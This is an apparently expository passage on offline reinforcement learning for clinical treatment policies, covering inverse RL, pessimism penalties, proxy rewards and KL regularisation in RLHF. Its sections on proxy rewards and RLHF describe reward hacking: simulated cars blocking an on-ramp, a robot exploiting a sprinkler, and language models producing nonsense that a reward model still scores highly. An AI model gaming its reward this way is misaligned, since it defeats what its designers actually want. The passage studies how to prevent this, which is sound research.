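That saving depends on the expert always choosing the same action in a given state. Both algorithms infer the expert's action in a state from any one trajectory that visits it. In the three-action log, that action could be A, B or C, so the theory doesn't directly cover a hospital where clinicians disagree.

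Lazzati and colleagues suggest using PIRLO as a sanity check on a proposed reward. It sorts rewards into those that almost certainly make the expert optimal, those that almost certainly don't, and those that can't be classified from the data. They tried this on highway driving data with interpretable rewards.

### What expert records leave out

Lazzati and colleagues also prove that logs containing only the expert's own actions restrict the inner set to rewards that give the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any other action in the same state. An action that nobody tried might lead to exactly the same next states as the expert's action. Only the immediate rewards would then differ, so the expert's must be at least as high.

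The HIV reward from the earlier experiments shows how restrictive this is. It penalises drugs immediately, but the benefit of controlling the virus comes later. If the expert always gives drugs in some state, withholding them there would earn a higher immediate reward, so the simulator's true reward can't be in the inner set, however many expert trajectories the analyst collects.

The remaining reward functions mostly favour the expert's actions. Lazzati and colleagues point out that this brings the method close to *behavioural cloning*, which copies the expert's actions without using a reward. Data on other actions help because, if the analyst knows that one of them leads to different next states, the inner set includes reward functions that give it a higher immediate reward than the expert's action.

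### Grading a reward by the expert's shortfall

In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati and colleagues accept a reward if the expert's shortfall is below a cut-off, which the designer can adjust to allow for estimation error. Suppose a shortfall of up to 0.2 is acceptable, but estimates can be off by 0.18, which was the error in the value of "always C" when the log had thirteen C episodes. A cut-off of 0.02 (0.2 minus 0.18) prevents false acceptances, but it would also reject equal weights, whose true shortfall is 0.099, even if the estimate were exactly right.

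The test also depends only on how well the expert does. In the muffin example, the expert falls short by 0.01 because cake is worth that much more than the muffin. Swapping the values of cake and soup doesn't change the shortfall. Lazzati and colleagues consider this appropriate, because watching someone choose a muffin provides no information about cake or soup.

For a batch learner, though, the two rewards could be very different. If the log has hundreds of episodes with cake and none with soup, the analyst can evaluate the best policy for the first reward but not for the second.

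### Choosing one reward from the set

To train a policy, the analyst has to decide how to use the set of rewards that fit the logged behaviour. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* distinguishes three approaches: pick any reward in the set, plan for the worst one, or minimise the average shortfall over all of them. A policy's value is linear in the reward, so the policy with the smallest average shortfall is the best policy for the average reward, and the analyst only has to plan once.

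The average depends on which rewards the analyst includes. If every action's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, some policies are optimal for more of the possible rewards than others, so the average favours them before anyone looks at the data. The paper proposes a different range of rewards that removes this bias and gives a formula for the average.

Averaging the weights doesn't keep the policy close to the logged behaviour. In the three-action example, the non-negative weights within the 0.2 tolerance average to (0.5, 0.5), and the best policy for that average is to always choose C.

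Kim and colleagues choose the reward that most separates the demonstrators from a baseline policy that the analyst believes to be much worse. If there is no better baseline, they suggest a policy that picks actions uniformly at random. Suppose we apply this method to the three-action log and give the actions non-negative rewards that sum to one. Clinicians choose C much less often than the baseline does, so C gets zero, and A and B share the total. The reward therefore favours common actions.

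The rule doesn't work for feature weights here because it cannot distinguish between them. Under any non-negative weights that sum to one, choosing the three actions equally often is worth 0.533, while past behaviour is worth 0.501. The supposedly bad baseline therefore outperforms the clinicians by the same amount whatever the weights.

Kim and colleagues' method is more useful when demonstrators know different things. They tested it on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one shortcut and otherwise took the ordinary route. They measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short under the learned reward, so lower numbers are better.

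| Method | One demonstrator | Twenty demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Separate limit for each demonstrator | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Maximum entropy, fitted to the pooled data | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The maximum-entropy method fits one probabilistic model of noisy choice to all the demonstrators' data. Only one of the twenty demonstrators uses each shortcut, so using it looks like a rare mistake. Kim and colleagues instead require the reward to make each demonstrator nearly optimal, which preserves the evidence from the one who uses the shortcut. This could matter in a hospital if a few clinicians have found a better treatment.

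But the analyst has to specify how suboptimal each demonstrator might be. If nobody knows, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with a loose limit on suboptimality and tightening it while monitoring performance on validation data. With only a hospital log, measuring that performance again raises the problem of off-policy evaluation.

### Learning a cautious reward with CLARE

A reward that fits the expert's data may still assign high values to situations the expert never met. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CLARE*, try to prevent this by making the reward itself cautious. They use expert data together with a more varied, lower-quality log, and first train a group of neural networks to predict what happens after each action. The algorithm then alternates between two steps:

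1. Update the reward, raising it on selected logged data and lowering it wherever the current policy goes in the learned model.
2. Improve the policy in the learned model, using the new reward.

The reward update minimises

$$Z_\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat\rho^{\pi}}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\rho^{E}}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\rho^{D}}[\beta r]+Z_\beta\,\psi(r)$$

The first average is over the policy's simulated visits, the second is over the expert data, and the third is over all the logged data. The weights β determine how much each logged example counts, Z_β keeps the terms in balance, and ψ discourages extreme rewards. If the policy reaches a situation that isn't in the data, only the first term applies, so the reward falls. If the policy visits situations as often as they appear in the weighted data, the upward and downward pushes on their rewards cancel.

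Yue and colleagues set β according to how well the neural networks predict each outcome. If the networks' uncertainty about an expert example is above a threshold u, that example loses its weight, which is split equally among all the examples the networks predict reliably. Suppose there are 10,000 expert examples and 10,000 from a lower-quality log. The predictions are unreliable for 2,000 of the expert examples and reliable for 16,000 examples overall. Each of those 16,000 then gains an eighth of an ordinary expert example's weight, including those from the lower-quality log.

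They derive this scheme from a bound on how far the learned policy can fall short of the expert. The bound includes the model's average prediction error multiplied by 2γ/(1 − γ), which is 198 at γ = 0.99. An average error of 1% therefore adds 1.98 to the bound, when no policy can fall short by more than 2 on their scale. This makes the bound more useful for designing the algorithm than for guaranteeing the result.

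Yue and colleagues tested CLARE on four simulated robots using 10,000 examples at a time. The table shows scores for expert data alone and for an equal mixture of expert and random data. "Best rival" is the highest score among the five other methods they ran.

| Robot | Expert's score | CLARE, expert data | Best rival, expert data | CLARE, mixed data | Best rival, mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
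| Walker2d | 5,010 | 4,991 | 2,445 | 2,874 | 257 |
| Hopper | 3,603 | 2,605 | 2,854 | 1,892 | 524 |
| Ant | 5,173 | 3,940 | 1,798 | 1,960 | 1,000 |
| Half-Cheetah | 10,749 | 4,975 | 3,751 | 1,114 | 124 |

CLARE did best in seven of these eight comparisons, and in all four with a mixture of expert and medium-quality data. It matched the expert only on Walker2d, although Yue and colleagues report that, with enough data, it reached expert performance on every robot. Making only the planner cautious wasn't enough in these tests, since one rival that combined a cautious planner with ordinary maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning never scored above 114.

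It is harder to tell how much of CLARE's success comes from the reward, because the policy update also includes a penalty for moving away from logged actions. Yue and colleagues added the penalty because it sped up training. They also recommend tuning the threshold u, since the best value varied between robots. They could run each version in a simulator, but a hospital would have to choose u without trying the policies on patients.

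*BiCQL-ML* (2025) avoids training an explicit policy. It infers the reward from the value estimates of conservative Q-learning, the method behind DeepVent.

### Explaining clinicians or checking a proposal

An analyst uses inverse reinforcement learning to find out what the people in the log were optimising. The designer in the earlier sections only needs to know whether a proposed reward is safe to optimise with these data, and finding out what clinicians wanted may not answer that question.

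If clinicians are exactly optimal under a reward, no policy can improve on them under that reward. Improvement is possible only if the method for inferring rewards tolerates some suboptimal behaviour. A larger tolerance allows for more mistakes by clinicians, but it also admits rewards whose best policies may depart further from what clinicians did.

A learner trained on a reward from the inner set may still stray from the logged behaviour. Every reward in that set makes the expert's policy optimal, but other policies may be optimal too, and under the zero reward all of them are. Kim and colleagues suggest requiring actions that no demonstrator took to be worse by some margin, which breaks such ties in favour of the logged actions.

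In the three-action example, weights of (−0.5, −0.5) explain the clinicians' behaviour best, since the clinicians fall only 0.001 short of optimal under them. But a designer who knows that both features are good would reject these weights immediately. Weights of (0.7, 0.3) explain the log much less well, with a shortfall of 0.199, but they pass both of the admissibility tests that Prasad and colleagues use. The designer can choose them without believing that clinicians were pursuing that reward, because the designer wants it and the log has 495 episodes of A to check the resulting policy against.

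## Subtracting a penalty for leaving the data

A designer can keep the original reward and subtract a penalty when the learned policy departs from the data, instead of changing the weights to suit the log. Researchers may measure this departure by how much the policy's choice of actions differs from past behaviour, how uncertain a model's predictions of an action's outcome are, or how rarely the action appears in the log.

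Many of these methods are forms of *pessimism*, which means scoring actions by a cautious estimate that is lower where data are scarce. Conservative Q-learning, the method behind DeepVent, applies pessimism to value estimates, while the methods below mostly apply it to the reward.

### Charging for different actions

Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built a framework called BRAC to compare methods that keep a policy near the behaviour policy. These methods have two parts. A *critic* estimates the long-run value of each action, and an *actor* adjusts the policy towards actions that the critic rates highly. In the *value penalty* version, the critic estimates

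$$V(s)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}\Big[R_t-\beta\,D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t),\,\pi_b(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

where D measures how far apart the two policies' action probabilities are in a state, and β sets the price. A common choice for D is the *KL divergence*:

$$\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_b)=\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_b(a)}$$

It is zero when the policies are identical and grows as the new policy favours actions that were rare before.

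In the *policy penalty* version, the critic learns ordinary values, and only the actor's objective includes a penalty for departing from the behaviour policy. Unlike the value penalty, this version does not count future departures when choosing the current action. Suppose clinicians use two treatments equally often, but after the first one the new policy's next choice would have a KL divergence of 3 from theirs. With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the value penalty lowers the first treatment's value by 0.27 when the policy is choosing between the two. The policy penalty applies only at the next step, when it is too late to choose the other treatment.

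Wu and colleagues tested these versions on four simulated robots, with five logs of a million steps for each. The value penalty did slightly better in most cases. The choice between the KL divergence and three other measures made little difference, and a fixed β did slightly better than one adjusted during training.

The choice of β and learning rate mattered much more. For each version, Wu and colleagues tried 30 combinations and kept the one whose policies performed best in the simulator. A hospital can't choose settings that way. They checked whether the critic's own estimates could identify the best settings instead, but the estimates were a poor guide. In early experiments with smaller logs, they also struggled to find settings that worked consistently across repeated training runs.

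### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a one-step problem, we can work out exactly what a KL penalty does. The learner maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)R(a)-\beta\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_b(a)}$$

Define a new policy by reweighting the behaviour policy:

$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\pi_b(a)\,e^{R(a)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_a\pi_b(a)\,e^{R(a)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives R(a) = β ln(π\*(a)/π_b(a)) + β ln Z. If we substitute this into the objective, the π_b terms cancel and leave

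$$\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π\*, so π\* is the best policy. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, an action with zero probability under the original policy must keep zero probability, however high its reward.

In the three-action example with equal weights, C's reward is 0.1 higher than A's or B's. At β = 0.1, this difference multiplies C's share by about e before rescaling, so the share rises from 1% to only 2.7%.

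| β | Share of C | KL divergence from past behaviour | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | under 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 2.7% | 0.01 | 973 |
| 0.02 | 60% | 2.1 | 28 |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 4.6 | 10 |

A and B keep equal shares throughout.

In the table, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.02 takes the policy from nearly copying clinicians to choosing C most of the time, and removes most of the evidence for evaluating it. β is in units of reward, so doubling all the weights has the same effect as halving β.

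### Charging for uncertainty about what happens next

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, want the policy to be able to leave the data when the gain is worth the risk. They use the log to train a model that predicts the next state, then train a policy inside that model with the reward

$$\tilde R(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here u(s, a) is an upper limit on the model's error after action a in state s. The choice of λ depends on how much a wrong prediction can distort a policy's value. At each step, the distortion is γ times the difference between the average future value of the predicted next states and that of the real ones. If rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, future values are at most R_max/(1 − γ) in size, so λ = γR_max/(1 − γ) covers the worst case. A policy's value in the penalised model is then never higher than its real value.

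This guarantees that the policy that scores best in the penalised model has a real value at least that of any other policy, minus 2λ times the other policy's total expected model error. The factor of two arises because the model may undervalue the other policy, and the penalty then lowers its score again. The model learned from past behaviour, so its error there should be small, and the new policy shouldn't do much worse than past behaviour.

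The λ in the theory can be very large. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, it is 99, so a model error of 0.01 gives a penalty of 0.99, about the size of the largest possible reward. In practice, Yu and colleagues choose λ by hand and replace u with the largest spread predicted by any of a group of neural networks, a substitute that has no theoretical guarantee.

That spread reflects randomness in outcomes as well as lack of data. If patients respond very differently to a drug, the penalty may stay high even after thousands of examples. In the three-action example, by contrast, nothing follows the action and its reward is known, so there is nothing to predict. The theoretical penalty is therefore zero, and the policy takes C every time.

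### Charging for rarity

We can account for sparse data more simply by counting how often each action appears in a state. The error in an average typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, so we could subtract 1/√n from each action's reward. With equal weights, C then scores 0.6 − 1/√10, or about 0.28, and A scores 0.5 − 1/√495, or about 0.46, so the policy picks A or B.

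This penalty falls as the log grows because it depends on the count, which measures how much evidence there is. If clinicians kept choosing the actions in the same proportions, C would overtake A at about 7,400 episodes. A KL penalty with a fixed β would still hold C at 2.7% after a million episodes, because KL divergence measures how much the policy departs from the clinicians' habits.

Counting doesn't work when every patient's recorded state is slightly different. Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Soft Behavior Regularization*, instead train a network to imitate the log and use its action probabilities. In each state, their penalty is

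$$\alpha\;\frac{d^{\pi_b}(s)}{d^{\pi}(s)}\;\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,\big[-\ln\pi_b(a\mid s)\big]$$

where d(s) is the share of time a policy spends in state s. Leaving out the ratio, at α = 0.1 the charge is 0.46 for C and 0.07 for A, so A again comes out ahead. Unlike the KL divergence, this penalty gives no credit for spreading choices across several actions, because they expect the best policy learned from a log to be nearly deterministic.

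The ratio in front of the penalty is meant to give the policy more freedom in states where confidence is high. But it is small when the new policy visits a state much more often than the people in the log did. If they spent 1% of their time in a state and the new policy spends 10%, the penalty there falls by 90%, even though the log may contain little data about that state.

### BRAC and MOPO on the same logs

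Yu and colleagues compared MOPO with BRAC's value penalty on D4RL, a standard set of logs from simulated robots. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. The table shows their results averaged over three robots, with behavioural cloning labelled "imitation".

| Who produced the log | Imitation | BRAC | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| An untrained policy | 4.5 | 13.5 | 20.2 |
| A partly trained policy | 23.9 | 53.0 | 29.4 |
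| A policy at every stage of its training | 20.5 | 15.9 | 53.2 |
| Better and worse policies combined | 51.4 | 37.6 | 43.9 |

MOPO did best when the log contained varied behaviour, which helps a model learn what different actions do, while BRAC did best when one partly trained policy had produced the whole log. A hospital log could resemble either, depending on how much clinicians differ in how they treat patients.

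In another test, Yu and colleagues took a log of a robot running and rewarded the learner for jumping as well. MOPO scored 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best episode in the log and 1,070 for the better version of BRAC. Going beyond the log is useful when the model is right, but a cautious hospital would want to limit it.

These results are from 2020 and aren't a guide to the best current scores. More recent findings on MOPO's approach are mixed. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO often fails to reach expert-level performance even when the log contains an expert's behaviour. The 2020 results include an extreme case, a combined log on which imitation scored 112 and MOPO scored 24. In robotics, *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) pairs MOPO's penalty with a newer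 kind of model and reports success on real robots.

### How a constant can make a learner cautious

Adding a constant to every reward loosens the ratio test of Prasad and colleagues, even when the best policy stays the same. Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) show in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* that adding a constant can also make a value-learning algorithm more cautious.

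This happens because a neural network's value estimates usually start near zero. If the constant b is large and positive, the correct values are far above zero. Training on the log raises the estimates for familiar actions, but the estimates for unfamiliar actions stay low, so the learner avoids unfamiliar actions. If episodes never end, adding b has the same effect as keeping the original rewards and starting every estimate at −b/(1 − γ).

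Suppose that in the three-action example, training has moved the estimated value of A 99% of the way from zero to its correct value, but that of C only 90% of the way, because C appears so rarely.

| Constant added | Estimate for A | Estimate for C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.495 | 0.540 | C |
| 1 | 1.485 | 1.440 | A |

If training were completed, the estimates in the second row would reach 1.5 and 1.6, and the learner would choose C again. The caution therefore depends on when training stops, and on the network not raising its estimates for unfamiliar actions just because they resemble familiar ones.

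Sun and colleagues report that a positive constant improves several existing offline algorithms. A negative constant instead encourages the learner to try unfamiliar actions. This can help if the learner is free to experiment, but with a fixed log it recreates the problem Brunskill pointed out for importance sampling, where a policy with no evidence to support it can rank highest.

### When the reward itself is wrong

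The methods so far assume the reward is correct and address problems with the data. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) examine in *Correlated Proxies* how a penalty can help when the reward is only a *proxy*, an imperfect stand-in for what the designer wants. They assume the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation r across the states and actions a *base policy* visits. In a hospital, the base policy would be past behaviour.

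For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for good traffic flow when people drive normally. But in a simulation, cars trained to maximise average speed blocked an on-ramp so that traffic on the highway could go faster. People almost never do this, so it hardly affected the correlation between average speed and good traffic flow under normal driving.

Let d^π(s, a) be the discounted share of time that a policy spends taking action a in state s, and d^b the same for the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues measure the departure with the χ² divergence:

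$$\chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\big(d^{\pi}(s,a)-d^{b}(s,a)\big)^2}{d^{b}(s,a)}$$

They prove that

$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Each gain is the improvement over the base policy divided by that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. The new policy may only use state–action pairs that the base policy sometimes visits.

The proof is short. Rescale both rewards so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 under the base policy, and call them Z for the true reward and Z̃ for the proxy. The difference Z̃ − rZ is the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain. Under the base policy, it has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 + r² − 2r², which is 1 − r². Its mean under the new policy is

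$$\sum_{s,a}(\tilde Z-rZ)(d^\pi-d^b)=\sum_{s,a}\Big[\sqrt{d^b}\,(\tilde Z-rZ)\Big]\left[\frac{d^\pi-d^b}{\sqrt{d^b}}\right]\le\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}$$

The last step applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds a sum of products using the sizes of the two sets of factors. The left-hand side is the proxy gain minus r times the true gain, so rearranging gives the result.

In the three-action example, suppose the designer uses weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and C has a serious side effect that neither feature records. The proxy reward for C is 0.6, but its true reward is −1. The true rewards for A and B are 0.7 and 0.3. Because C is so rare, the correlation between proxy and true reward under past behaviour is still 0.77.

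| Policy | Proxy gain | χ² | Guaranteed true gain | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| Always C | 0.50 | 99 | −7.6 | −6.0 |

Both policies look better than past behaviour under the proxy, but the bound guarantees an improvement only for A, and C is in fact much worse.

Equal weights are harder to deal with. A and B then earn the same proxy reward, so all the variation in the proxy comes from C. If r is positive, C's true reward must be above average, and the penalty coefficient from the theorem is always small enough to let the policy take C every time. If C is harmful, r is negative and the theorem doesn't apply. The log doesn't record the true reward, so the designer has to judge which case holds.

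The bound also implies that a designer with a mediocre proxy can't have both a large guaranteed improvement and a policy that the log can evaluate well. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the guaranteed gain can't exceed √χ² × (1 − √(1 − r²))/r. With r = 0.5, guaranteeing a gain of one standard deviation therefore requires a χ² of about 14. In a one-step problem, when the log matches the behaviour policy's probabilities, the effective sample size is N/(1 + χ²), which here is about a fifteenth of the log.

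### Small changes that add up

Laidlaw and colleagues also show that a penalty based only on action probabilities can't give this kind of guarantee. Suppose past behaviour has a 1% chance of leaving a good state at each step, and a new policy raises the chance to 2%. The KL divergence at that step is only 0.004, but in their example, with γ = 0.99, the time in the good state falls by a third.

They tested this on four simulated tasks besides language models. The proxy reward left out congestion on the on-ramp in the traffic task and the political damage from some decisions in the epidemic task. In the insulin task, it rewarded cheap treatment and left out the patient's health. In the fourth task, a robot watering tomatoes got extra reward for standing under a sprinkler, where all the plants looked watered. The table shows the true reward (higher is better), in thousands for traffic and insulin.

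| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL, actions only | χ², actions only | KL, states and actions | χ², states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Including states in the penalty made a large difference in the insulin task, because a policy could stay close to the usual doses, giving only slightly less insulin each time, while the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. The advantage of χ² over KL was smaller in most tasks, and in the epidemic task a KL penalty based on states alone did best, at −10.24.

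These results use the coefficient that did best under the true reward, which a designer normally couldn't measure. The choice of coefficient can be critical. In the traffic task, a χ² coefficient of 0.00004 gave the −1.15 in the table, while 0.00001 gave −54.35, almost as bad as using no penalty.

Laidlaw and colleagues also let the learner interact with the simulator, and they point out that batch learning is a different problem. Their method trains a network to distinguish the two policies' states and actions, using fresh examples from both. With only logged data, the analyst would have to estimate which states the new policy would reach, using a learned model or importance weights, and those estimates are least reliable when the new policy is far from the one that produced the data.

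### The same penalty in language models

Developers use a similar method to fine-tune language models. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, they train a reward model on people's judgements of different answers, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Too much of this training can make the language model produce nonsense that the reward model still scores highly. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the most popular safeguard is a KL penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model, called the *reference*.

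Choosing between penalising actions and penalising states makes little difference when a language model generates text. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the two KL penalties are equivalent in this case, because the state is the text so far and only one sequence of words leads to it. This reasoning doesn't apply to medical treatment, because a patient's condition can't be worked out from the treatments alone.

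A χ² penalty still rises much faster than a KL penalty for unusual outputs. In the three-action example, "always C" has a KL divergence about 6.5 times that of "always A", but a χ² divergence 97 times as large. Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two penalties on a small language model, using a weak reward model as the proxy and a stronger one as the true reward. Another language model then judged how often the trained model's answers were better than the original model's.

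| Penalty | True reward | Median win rate | Range over five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.16 | not given | not given |
| KL | 16.81 | 51.5% | 11.9% to 53.8% |
| χ² | 16.94 | 52.8% | 52.0% to 54.0% |

The original model's true reward was 16.37, so both penalties allowed only a small improvement. The main advantage of χ² was consistency, since one of the five KL runs went badly wrong.

More recent studies have found other problems with KL penalties. *ARMOR* (2026) raised the coefficient as high as 1.0 and measured the KL divergence in both directions. KL(π‖π_ref), which the penalty uses, fell sharply. KL(π_ref‖π), which is large when the new model has nearly stopped giving answers that the reference gives, fell much more slowly. The "Always A" policy is an extreme example. Its KL divergence from past behaviour is only 0.70, but the divergence in the other direction is infinite because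 the policy never takes B or C.

Some developers replace the reference with the latest model during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k rounds of this at β have, in theory, the same optimal policy as one round at β/k. In the three-action example, five rounds at β = 0.1 would raise C's share from 2.7% to 60%, although the penalty in each round seems cautious. In the study's language-model experiments, however, resetting the reference gave a significantly higher true reward than lowering β, so the theory doesn't fully describe what happens in training.

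*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that some large training runs now work without any KL penalty. One example is training on reasoning problems with rule-based rewards, which are harder to exploit than a learned reward model. The paper also argues that a KL penalty limits the damage from a bad proxy but does not fix the proxy. These points concern KL penalties, so they don't show whether the advantage of χ² in a small experiment would carry over to larger models.

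### What the coefficient hides

With equal weights and β = 0.1, a clinician who looked at the reward would expect the policy to favour C, but it takes C in fewer than 3% of cases because the penalty outweighs the reward. This is not obvious from the weights or from β. If the designer instead changes the weights to 0.61 and 0.39, the clinician can see that the first feature counts about one and a half times as much as the second, and can object.

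An analyst also can't tell from the coefficient how far the policy will move. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that a KL penalty is equivalent to a limit on the KL divergence, but the analyst learns the limit only after solving the problem. In the example, cutting β from 0.1 to 0.02 raises the divergence about two hundredfold. An analyst could report the divergence, or the share of decisions that would change, alongside β.

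Changing the weights can move the policy far from past behaviour even when the new weights look moderate. Weights of 0.61 and 0.39, for example, produce a policy that never takes B, which clinicians chose in almost half the episodes. A KL penalty keeps B in use and directly measures how far the policy's actions depart from the clinicians'. It also leaves the designer's stated aims unchanged, whereas the search over weights by Prasad and colleagues once turned the reintubation penalty into a reward.

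A strong penalty can also make a policy look sensible under a bad reward, and batch learners sometimes do well even with deliberately wrong rewards, as the next section describes. Clinicians may therefore approve of the policy's actions without having checked the reward. One way to check it is to train the policy with and without the penalty and show clinicians the cases where the two versions choose different actions. In the three-action example, they would see that only the penalty stops the policy from choosing C, and could explain why they avoid C themselves.

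## When the data hold the policy in place whatever the reward

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that changing the reward often doesn't change the learned policy, although the methods so far rely on it doing so. They replaced the rewards in standard logs with wrong ones and ran ordinary batch learning algorithms on the altered logs. On some logs, the learned policies did about as well as, or better than, policies trained on the true reward.

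One example is the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to move forward quickly without falling. The true reward gives a point for every step the robot stays upright, plus more for speed. Under the negative of that reward, the best policy is to fall over immediately. In one log, the robot fell after 457 steps on average. A policy trained on that log with the negative reward stayed up for 998 of 1,000 steps. It scored 91.5, compared with 84.8 for a policy trained on the true reward.

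### Three wrong rewards and five algorithms

Li and colleagues used three wrong rewards: zero at every step, a random number between 0 and 1, and the negative of the true reward. They tried each on 15 logs from D4RL, the collection used to compare BRAC and MOPO, with five logs of different quality for each of three robots (hopper, walker2d and halfcheetah). They also recorded logs for 15 tasks from Meta-World, in which a robot arm does tasks such as opening a door or inserting a peg.

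Li and colleagues ran five algorithms. ATAC and PSPI are provably pessimistic. Conservative Q-learning and implicit Q-learning are popular in practice. The decision transformer predicts the next action from a target total reward and has no explicit pessimism. They trained about 16,000 agents, including the runs used to choose settings.

### Why a wrong reward may do little harm

Li and colleagues prove that a learner that is pessimistic enough approximately solves this problem, where r̃ is whatever reward the log contains:

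$$\max_\pi V_{\tilde r}^{\pi}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbb{1}\big[d^b(s_t,a_t)=0\big]\right]\le 0$$

Here d^b(s, a) is how often the process that produced the log visits state s and takes action a. The *support* of the data is the set of state-action pairs with nonzero frequency. The constraint requires the policy to always stay within the support.

The constraint follows from the algorithms' guarantees, though it isn't written into the algorithms themselves. The guarantees cover every reward that agrees with the log on the support, including r̃ minus a large penalty for leaving the support. The learned policy has to do nearly as well as possible under that reward too, so it can't leave the support often.

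If the result of every action is certain, the penalty is large enough when it exceeds the most a policy could gain by leaving the support. In a 20-step episode with rewards between −1 and 1, that gain is at most 40, so a penalty of 41 is enough. Li and colleagues set the penalty this way for all problems with fixed-length episodes, but it can be too small when results are partly random. If an action leaves the support 1% of the time, for one step, the average penalty is only 0.41, so a learner would still choose the action if it gained one point.

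The constraint says nothing about whether staying in the support is good. That depends on the data, and Li and colleagues define *positive data bias* to measure it. Let r be the true reward, and let Π_δ(r̃) contain the policies that solve the constrained problem to within δ, in both value and constraint. The data are 1/ε-positively biased for a set of possible rewards if, for every δ ≥ 0,

$$\max_{\tilde r}\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi_\delta(\tilde r)}\big(V_r^{*}-V_r^{\pi}\big)\;\le\;\varepsilon+O(\delta)$$

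The choice of reward can't do much harm if even the worst policy that any reward in the set could produce inside the data is within ε of the best under the true reward.

Logs from an optimal policy have infinite positive bias, because a learned policy can stay within them only by acting optimally. Logs of poor behaviour can also have a strong positive bias.

### The key and the lava

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid where the agent has 20 steps to reach a key and should avoid lava. In 100 of the 500 logged episodes, the agent takes the best route to the key, and in the other 400 it walks into lava. The recording stops when the agent touches lava, but an agent that reaches the key stays there until the end.

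Imitation follows the most common route, into the lava, and earns −1.19. A pessimistic algorithm called PEVI reaches the key and earns 0.92, the best possible score, whether it is trained on the true reward or any of the three wrong ones.

PEVI gives a very low value to any state from which the log records no further action, and subtracts β/√n for each step that appears in it n times. Suppose every reward is zero, β = 1, the two routes separate at the first step, and the lava comes after five moves.

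| Route | Charge for logged steps | Value where the log stops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the lava | 5 × 1/√400 = 0.25 | −16 | −16.25 |
| To the key | 20 × 1/√100 = 2 | 0 | −2 |

The route to the key is better even though it earns no reward, because it is the only one that doesn't run out of data. Li and colleagues call this a *length bias*, meaning that the longer trajectories in the log are also the better ones. It often arises when someone stops an episode because it is going badly.

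But the rule for ending episodes already contains the designer's knowledge that lava is bad and the key is good, so the recorded data supply that knowledge and the reward no longer has to.

### Which logs needed the true reward

The table shows ATAC's scores on D4RL, where an expert scores 100. "Medium" logs come from one partly trained policy and "medium-replay" logs from a policy at many stages of training. "Medium-expert" logs combine medium and expert data.

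| Log | Average in the log | Imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 14.8 | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| Halfcheetah, medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
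| Halfcheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| Halfcheetah, expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

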